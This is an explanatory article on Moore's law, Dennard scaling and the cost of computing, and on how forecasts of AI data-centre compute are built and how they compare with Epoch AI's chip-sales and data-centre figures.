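# Moore's law and the growth of AI data-centre capacity in compute forecasts

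## Moore's law, price-performance and the units of AI compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power, the amount of arithmetic that chips can do in a given time. Developers need a great deal of it to train AI models and more to run them afterwards. Most of it is in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips called accelerators. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's TPUs are another kind. A compute forecast estimates how much of this capacity will exist in a future year. Such forecasts usually combine the trend in how much computing each chip or dollar delivers with the trend in how many chips companies make, house and power.

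People tend to call the first trend "Moore's law". They now use the name loosely to cover the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of computers, the energy they use and the price of a calculation. These improved together for about thirty years, then began to improve at different rates.

### What Moore claimed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. An integrated circuit is a circuit whose transistors and other components all sit on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965) explained that the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. With fewer, each component is expensive because the silicon and package cost much the same however little they hold, and with more, the cost per component rises because more chips come out defective.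 Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965 and thought it was doubling roughly every year. Extending that trend, he projected about 1,000 components per chip by 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend, having drawn the line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's short online history, *1965*.

Moore's original claim concerns how many components fit on the chip that makes each component cheapest. The cost of a component is different from the cost of a calculation. Moore also remarked in passing that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, which turned out to matter a lot.

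Ten years later the forecast had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. The component count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on gaps and wiring. This was the largest contribution and the closest to running out, since he saw room for perhaps another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

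A doubling every two years is growth by a factor of about 1.41 a year. To convert any yearly growth factor *g* into a doubling time in years, the formula is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

If something grows 2.5 times a year, then *T* = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, putting more components on a chip also made computers faster. This was not inevitable, and it owes much to a set of rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in a 1974 paper. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints the paper.

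Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor. The transistor then switches *k* times as fast. The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of *k* and voltage squared by *k*², so the energy falls by *k*³. But *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each switching *k* times as often, so the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before. With *k* at 1.4, a typical step between chip generations, a designer got twice the transistors and 1.4 times the speed for the same power.

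Real chips never followed these rules exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry kept its voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then roughly doubled clock frequency each generation, well beyond what shrinking alone provided. Power density rose about thirtyfold in the process.

Voltage limits ended the arrangement. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even when it is off. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered, on a scale set by temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change that. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltages fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards. Dennard, Cai and Kumar reached much the same view of Dennard's own rules in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006).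 They reported that leakage was already a significant part of total power at the 90-nanometre generation, and that cutting voltages further would have increased total power for the same performance. Shrinking transistors at constant voltage instead would quadruple power density in two generations.

A second obstacle was that the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026). That blog post dates the levelling-off of clock frequencies to 2007, while *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) places the end of Dennard scaling around 2004, so the mid-2000s is a reasonable approximate date.

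Transistor counts kept rising after that, and designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy. Dennard and colleagues estimated that the move from 65 to 32 nanometres, with a modest cut in voltage, could put four times as many processors on a chip within the same power, each about 32% faster. To benefit, the work has to split into many pieces that run at once. Spreadsheet work mostly doesn't split this way, but neural network training does, because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. This is a good part of why accelerators exist as a separate product.

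### The long-run cost of computing

Price-performance is the measure that matters most to buyers with a budget. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it for GPUs as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. This excludes the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

The usual source for the long run is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, in which the economist William Nordhaus (2007) gathered price and performance figures for 253 devices and expressed their speed as a multiple of that of a person doing sums by hand. One unit is roughly equivalent to adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. The real price of a unit of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the fall coming after the mid-1940s. Coyle and Hampton, at Cambridge, later applied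 a similar method to the central processors (CPUs) of ordinary computers up to 2022.

Both papers give their rates as logarithms, which are easy to misread as plain percentages. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so his "64 percent" is a fall of 47% a year. Coyle and Hampton used base 10, so their numbers look far too small if read as percentages. The table below puts both sets of rates on the same basis, and its last two columns are conversions from the published rates.

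| Series and period | Published rate (% a year) | Actual fall in cost per year | Time for a dollar to buy twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1945–1980 | 37 | 31% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus, after 1980 | 64 | 47% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs, 2000–2005 | 19.5 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs, 2005–2015 | 9.0 | 19% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs, 2015–2022 | 1.4 | 3% | 21 years |

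The last row overstates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, the speed of a single floating-point task, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that benchmark the doubling time is nearly eight years, which is still very slow. The two series also aren't exactly comparable, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. But the slowdown after 2005 is large, and its timing fits the end of Dennard scaling. GPU progress slowed too, though by much less.

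Nordhaus also found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. He took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months. He and many others attribute that figure to Moore's revision of the law, but Moore's 1975 text gives two years.

In forecasts of AI compute, "the historical schedule" means that a dollar buys twice as much computing about every two years. This pace is a convention. Actual progress since 1945 has at times been much faster and at times much slower, but two years is a round number that happens to match Moore's revision and is close to Nordhaus's rate for 1945–1980. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, also used a two-year doubling in a study of 470 GPUs. It interpreted Moore's law as a doubling in speed, while acknowledging that transistor density and computing per dollar are not strictly comparable. Whether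 accelerators still keep to the schedule is disputed.

### From wafer to powered data centre

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a useful example of how an accelerator is made because so much of the field measures computing capacity in H100s. Nvidia designs the chip but has no factory to make it. Firms such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan supply the wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then builds the circuits on them layer by layer over months. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light and machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. One wafer has room for about sixty H100 processors, or dies, including faulty ones that TSMC later discards. Each die has some 80 billion transistors, compared with the 50 components on Moore's cheapest chip of 1965.

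A die this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data if its memory were far away. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. TSMC mounts these stacks right beside the processor in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using its CoWoS process. Packaging needs its own production lines, so a company can have plenty of dies and still be short of accelerators.

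Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished packages on boards, typically eight H100s to a server, and fit the servers into racks with networking and cooling. Newer Nvidia systems hold 72 GPUs in one rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts. The buyers are mostly large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Before they can run the accelerators, they need a building, transformers, cooling equipment, and either a grid connection or their own generators.

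### Units

The basic unit of speed is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point) per second. A figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format, because using fewer bits per number makes arithmetic faster and less precise. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* notes that AI developers have been moving to lower precision, so a chart that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit figures partway will show a doubling that didn't come from better manufacturing.

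Total processing performance (TPP) accounts for number format by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit width. The H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit format. US export controls on chips use TPP to set their thresholds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the control threshold. That is consistent with the rule's lower limit of 1,600, which applies to chips with high performance per square millimetre.

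Analysts often convert different accelerators into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so an accelerator with twice the speed counts as two. This unit measures peak speed, which real programs fall well short of, and it ignores memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so for at least one important use the H100-equivalent missed a large part of the improvement.

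Builders of data centres count in gigawatts instead. A site with a gigawatt of capacity can draw a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some figures cover the whole site and others only the computers. If cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the computers use, a one-gigawatt site has about 830 megawatts for computing. The amount of compute per gigawatt also depends on how efficient the chips are. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) says this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts. That is around 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A real H100 can draw that much without counting the rest of its server, so newer, more efficient chips must be lowering the average. As they replace older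 ones, each gigawatt will support more compute.

### Stock, additions and chips in use

The 15 million figure is a stock, meaning the accumulated total. Additions are what companies sell or install in a given period, and confusing the two can make a forecast badly wrong. If a stock starts at 10 units and factories add 10 a year, it doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third, even though production is constant. For the stock to grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, additions must grow at the same rate, and at the end of each year 60% of the stock will be less than a year old.

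Sales are also easier to estimate than use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a count of chips sold or shipped, estimated largely from company revenues and press reports because most chipmakers don't publish volumes. Epoch AI is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. A chip in that count may be idle, in a warehouse waiting for a building with power or, if it is older, already scrapped. Many AI developers also rent their compute from cloud companies, so a chip's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI therefore makes separate estimates, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and running their models, whoever owns the hardware.

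## How a compute forecast is built

Forecasters usually calculate the growth rate of new computing power by multiplying two other growth rates. Some multiply the growth in computing power per unit of chip area by the growth in the total area that chipmakers produce. Others multiply the growth in computing power per dollar by the growth in spending. Both methods must give the same total, because every chip produced is also bought. The choice between them depends mostly on the available data. TSMC and the memory makers discuss their production plans a year or two ahead, while companies report their spending every quarter.

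### Two ways to split the same growth

Nvidia's B200, for example, belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Epoch AI counts it as about 2.5 H100s and puts its price at $37,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. The B200 also uses about twice as much silicon. A manufacturer can measure the 2.5-fold gain as 2 times the area multiplied by about 1.26 times the speed per unit of area. A buyer can measure it as 1.48 times the price multiplied by 1.71 times the speed per dollar.

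Chip area goes with speed per area, and spending goes with speed per dollar. Taking one factor from each pair leads to errors. A B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but multiplying its gain in area (2) by its gain in speed per dollar (1.71) gives 3.4. This is too high because it counts cheaper silicon twice. A dollar buys about 1.35 times as much chip area in a B200 as in an H100, which is part of why Nvidia's customers get both more area and more speed per dollar. Multiplying the gain in speed per area by the increase in spending gives 1.9, which is too low because neither number includes the cheaper silicon.

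In symbols, let *C* be the growth in new computing, *D* the growth in speed per unit of area, *A* the growth in area, *P* the growth in price-performance and *S* the growth in spending. Let *a* be the growth in chip area per dollar, so that *A* = *aS* and *P* = *aD*. Then

$$C = D \times A = P \times S, \qquad \text{but} \qquad A \times P = a \times C$$

A cross-pairing is therefore safe only if the price per square millimetre of chip stays the same. A more common mistake is to complete one pair and then add a factor from the other, as in "chips improve by a third a year, factories make two-thirds more of them, and computing also gets 40% cheaper". This counts the improvement in chips twice, because it accounts for most of the fall in the price of computing.

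A variant of the factory split uses the number of chips instead of their area. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) studied the largest clusters of accelerators that companies had assembled and found that their computing power doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so computing power per dollar must have grown about 1.3-fold a year. Performance grew faster per chip than per dollar because newer chips are larger and more expensive.

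### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much hardware would be available for this. He describes the chip-production part as an informed forecast from public information, relatively independent of the scenario's plot. It is a useful example because he shows nearly all of his steps.

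Dean forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He splits the growth into performance per unit of chip area, which rises by a factor of 1.35 a year, and production of chip area, which rises by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two gives 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25.

The 1.35 is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the successor to Blackwell, to be six times as fast as an H100 while using 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area over three years, or 1.36-fold a year. He attributed the last step, from Blackwell to Rubin, to a die 1.2 times as large, a 1.7-fold gain from TSMC's newer process and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. Those factors multiply to about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4-fold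 speed-up he needed.

To get the 1.65, Dean asked which stage of manufacturing would run short first. He ruled out the processor dies, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. He identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 1.6 times a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow at the same pace. Dean expected both to grow faster than that, doubling each year, but divided by 1.2 because each generation is harder to package and stack. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names the same two bottlenecks for 2025, so he appears to have picked the right ones.

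These are the main rows of Dean's table. Production is for the year and the stock is for the year's end.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Production (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
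| Total cost of ownership per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| AI data-centre spending | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1,000bn |
| Power needed by AI data centres (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is the product of the first two. From 2023 to 2027, performance per area rises 3.6-fold and area rises 8.3-fold, so yearly production grows 30-fold. Over the same period, spending rises 9.1-fold and the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by a factor of 3.3, which also gives 30-fold growth. Multiplying the factory figures by the fall in cost as well would overstate the forecast growth as 100-fold.

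In the years between, the spending and cost rows match the production rows less closely. Dividing 2025 spending by the 2025 unit cost gives 16 million H100-equivalents, while Dean's figure for factory production is 11 million. I would rely on the production rows for single years.

The scenario affects the production rows only in 2027, when Dean expects AI systems to help design specialised chips for running models. He therefore raises performance per area from the trend value of 2.2 to 2.4, which adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to that year's 60 million. This partly explains why growth from 10 to 100 million in two and three-quarter years works out at 2.31 times a year, slightly more than 2.25. After 2027, he expects processor dies to become scarce and growth in chip production to fall from 1.65 to around 1.25 times a year. With chips still improving at 1.35 times a year, total growth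 would drop to about 1.7. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later published its own forecast of a slowdown.

### Dean's forecast against the sales record

Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold by that date at about 20 million. The two figures are close, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

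Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Dean's stock is essentially accumulated production, so it is fairer to compare it with the 20 million sold.

Dean and Epoch AI also count different chips. Dean includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre, which covers chips about a quarter as good as an H100 or better. Epoch AI adds up the sales of five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), with records that begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. Its total therefore leaves out some older chips that Dean counts.

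The count also depends on how chips are converted to H100s. Dean uses TPP and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The two methods agree for most chips, but not for the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip that made up more than half of chip spending by late 2025. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed but about 3.8 by TPP, presumably because its 4-bit arithmetic is very fast. Nvidia had sold roughly 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, so switching to TPP would raise the count from 20 million to about 22 million. However, Dean had rated Blackwell at 2.5 H100s from its 16-bit speed, so the lower count is closer to what he was forecasting.

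The agreement on 2025 is also partly luck. Epoch AI's sales table, as it stood in January 2026, adds up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024, where Dean had 4 million and 8.5 million. By this count, his stock starts too high and then grows too slowly. It slightly more than doubles in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the actual stock tripled. His figure for production in 2024 was close, at 5 million against 5.3 million in the sales table.

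Computing power has since grown faster than Dean forecast. The total for all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Applying that growth to the January table's figure of about 12.6 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025 gives about 33 million for mid-2026. This is approximate because Epoch AI revises its estimates. Unless sales fell in the third quarter, the total reached 40 million, Dean's forecast for December 2026, around the end of September. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments that quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

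### Spending and price-performance since 2023

The buyer's split requires data on what people paid. Epoch AI has a quarterly table of spending on each type of accelerator and the performance per dollar of each, counting only the price of the chips and not servers or buildings. A quarter's overall price-performance is the average of the chips' figures, weighted by each chip's share of that quarter's spending. Multiplying this average by total spending gives the computing capacity added that quarter. The table below shows this calculation for three fourth quarters, and the last column converts the result into H100-equivalents at $26,000 each, the H100's price in 2025.

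| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | New computing (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $15.5bn | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5bn | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1bn | 2.32 | 5.38 |

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, spending rose 2.48-fold and price-performance 1.44-fold, so new computing capacity rose 3.6-fold, mostly because of higher spending. Over the following year, spending rose only 1.56-fold and price-performance 1.81-fold, so new capacity rose 2.8-fold. On these figures, better price-performance contributed more than higher spending in 2025.

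That second result depends on the GB300. The table uses TPP, so each GB300 counts as 3.8 H100s. If it counts as 2.5 and everything else stays the same, price-performance improved 1.47-fold in 2025, slightly less than spending grew, and new computing rose 2.3-fold. Measured by 8-bit speed, the GB300 is worse value than the older GB200 because it costs more and is no faster. Whether better chips or higher spending contributed more to growth in 2025 therefore depends on how much developers use 4-bit arithmetic.

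Neither yearly figure for price-performance is safe to extrapolate. Blackwell chips went from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and buyers can only make that switch once. While buyers stay on one generation, the gains are small. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when nearly everyone was buying H100s.

Rising spending probably became the main source of compute growth again in 2026. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had combined capital expenditure of $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year before. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing added each year has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, though its data does not yet include any sales of Rubin chips. If additions kept to that trend while chip spending grew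 as fast as capital expenditure, price-performance improved by only about 15%. This is a rough guess, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment.

### Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions

Forecasters split compute growth into computing per dollar and spending well before anyone had quarterly sales data. The draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Its central case assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years. It also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending on it would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest country's GDP. From 2025 on, computing per dollar therefore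 grows by a factor of about 1.32 a year and spending by about 1.41, so the computation used in the largest run grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

Her hardware assumption has held up reasonably well. It almost matches the 1.3 times a year implied by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, though it is slower than the 1.49 times a year that Epoch AI found for all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Her assumption that spending would rise 41% a year looks far too low for the period since 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Most of that won't go to any single training run, so it is only a rough test of her assumption.

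Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept the same two factors in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) but no longer set them in advance. In his model, price-performance improves as companies put more into hardware research, and investment speeds up once AI can do enough valuable work for investors to notice. A similar surge in investment soon followed. The amount of computing added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Price-performance did not jump at the same time, but this is little evidence against Davidson's model, because new chips take years to design.

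### From additions to the stock

All the growth rates so far apply most directly to additions. Ignoring retired chips for the moment, the growth factor of the stock is

$$\frac{\text{stock this year}}{\text{stock last year}} = 1 + \frac{\text{additions this year}}{\text{stock last year}}$$

Dean also applies his growth rate for production to the stock, which works as long as additions keep growing at a steady rate. When growth in additions changes, growth in the stock takes years to catch up, so a forecaster who watches only the stock will notice a slowdown late. Suppose additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year and the stock stands at 100 units, 60 of them added in the past year. Growth in additions then slows to 1.5-fold a year. The next year's additions are 90, so the stock still grows 1.9-fold. It then grows 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the following two years, and takes several more to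 settle near 1.5-fold.

In the January sales table, the stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024, or about 3.6-fold excluding the three designers whose sales the table only includes from that year. It roughly tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the 2.5-fold growth in additions. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, but that rate has further to fall, since the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

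This also explains some of the confusion over headline growth rates. Epoch AI says total available capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales. The period includes the 2023 surge, so the figure is well above the 2.5 times a year that additions have grown since 2024. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year compounds to 36-fold, and 2.5 times a year to 16-fold.

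Retirement hardly matters while additions grow this fast, because old chips are such a small part of the total. If additions grow by a factor *g* every year and each chip lasts *L* years, the retired share of all the computing power ever sold is

$$\text{retired share} = g^{-L}$$

Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. The next table shows the share of chips retired at both ends of that range.

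| Yearly growth of additions | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2 times | 58% | 33% |

At today's growth rates, ignoring chip retirement makes little difference to Epoch AI's totals. The correction in Dean's figures is similarly small. In most years, Dean's stock is slightly less than the previous year's stock plus production, and in 2025 the difference is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The assumed lifetime of a chip matters much more in a forecast where growth slows to 1.2 times a year. Two-thirds of everything ever sold is still running if chips last six years, compared with less than half if they last three.

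In the extreme case, annual additions stop growing. If chips last four years and additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would still rise about 2.5-fold over the next three years. After that, new chips would only replace retired ones. Constant spending is a milder case, since the same money buys more computing each year as long as price-performance keeps improving.

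## The view that the trends will hold to 2030

The simplest forecast is that additions of AI computing power will keep growing about 2.5-fold a year until 2030. Most of the evidence for it comes from Epoch AI, which has measured the growth in several ways and examined what might stop it. The case depends partly on past growth and partly on the claim that companies overcome supply shortages once enough money is at stake.

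### The record so far

Epoch AI gets its figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the computing power sold each quarter:

$$\ln q_t = a + bt, \qquad g = e^b$$

Here *q* is the number of H100-equivalents sold in a quarter, *t* is the time in years and *g* is the yearly growth factor. The 90% interval for *g* runs from 2.7 to 4.1. It reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line, but not the chance that the sales estimates are consistently wrong. For most chips, Epoch AI thinks true sales could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than its estimates. This would make the growth rate wrong only if the proportional error changed over time.

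The general shape of the curve doesn't depend much on these estimates, because Nvidia publishes its revenue. Epoch AI lists $11.3 billion from Nvidia's computing products in the financial year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after.

The slower rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 comes from an update that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published for Epoch AI on 29 October 2026. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by then but, as Epoch AI notes, had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. The rate therefore reflects earlier generations of chips.

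Growth was also fast before ChatGPT. The 2.5-fold yearly growth of the largest clusters, described in the previous section, goes back to 2019. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare then, and by 2024 xAI had built one with 200,000. The power needs of the leading clusters doubled every year. This suggests that growth of around 2.5-fold a year is not just a product of the recent boom, though it isn't a direct check on the sales figures, since the largest cluster can grow faster or slower than the world total.

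### The largest data centres

Large data centres are useful for forecasting because they are visible long before they open. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. It found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Colossus 1 in Memphis. The table shows some of the record holders. The figures from July 2026 onwards were projections when Epoch AI published them in June.

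| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
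| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The seven-month doubling means 3.3-fold growth a year, but the estimate is uncertain because it uses only ten past records. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and opening dates to allow for errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That seems right so far, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November 2026. Construction can continue even when no site sets a new record. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Abilene site and Cedar Rapids would each reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026, so several companies would have sites of nearly the same size.

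Epoch AI thinks the 2027 and 2028 openings would bring the record back to its trend, but they would only bring it close. Hyperion would be about 30% below the fitted line, which reaches a little over 5 million H100-equivalents when extended to January 2028. If every project opens on time, the record will have grown about threefold a year from Colossus 1 to Hyperion. Delays are more likely than early openings, and Epoch AI concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028.

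These projects support the extrapolation for about two years, but not through 2030. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction has not begun on many of the data centres that will matter in 2030.

### The 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published the fullest early argument that growth could continue, a study of whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Training runs are measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, whereas FLOP/s measures speed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

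Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the available power or chips.

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
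| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the supply of usable data.

Latency limits training speed, and adding more chips cannot remove that limit. Training takes many steps, and each has to finish before the next can start. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves the model less and less. Larger models also need more operations in sequence. At some point, a run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips the developer has.

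From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, about the same increase as from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including servers and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or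 roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could obtain about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's study covered only the technical limits and left open whether developers would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### What has changed since the study

Developers have since partly answered the question about money. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

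AI power capacity has also grown faster than the study allowed for. In Epoch AI's central case, AI data centres in the US would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, or 47% a year, reaching about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the maximum power draw of the world's AI chips alone at over 10 gigawatts. A whole data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, and about 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US. Together these figures imply around 14 gigawatts in the US, roughly double the central case, although some of those chips were still waiting to be installed.

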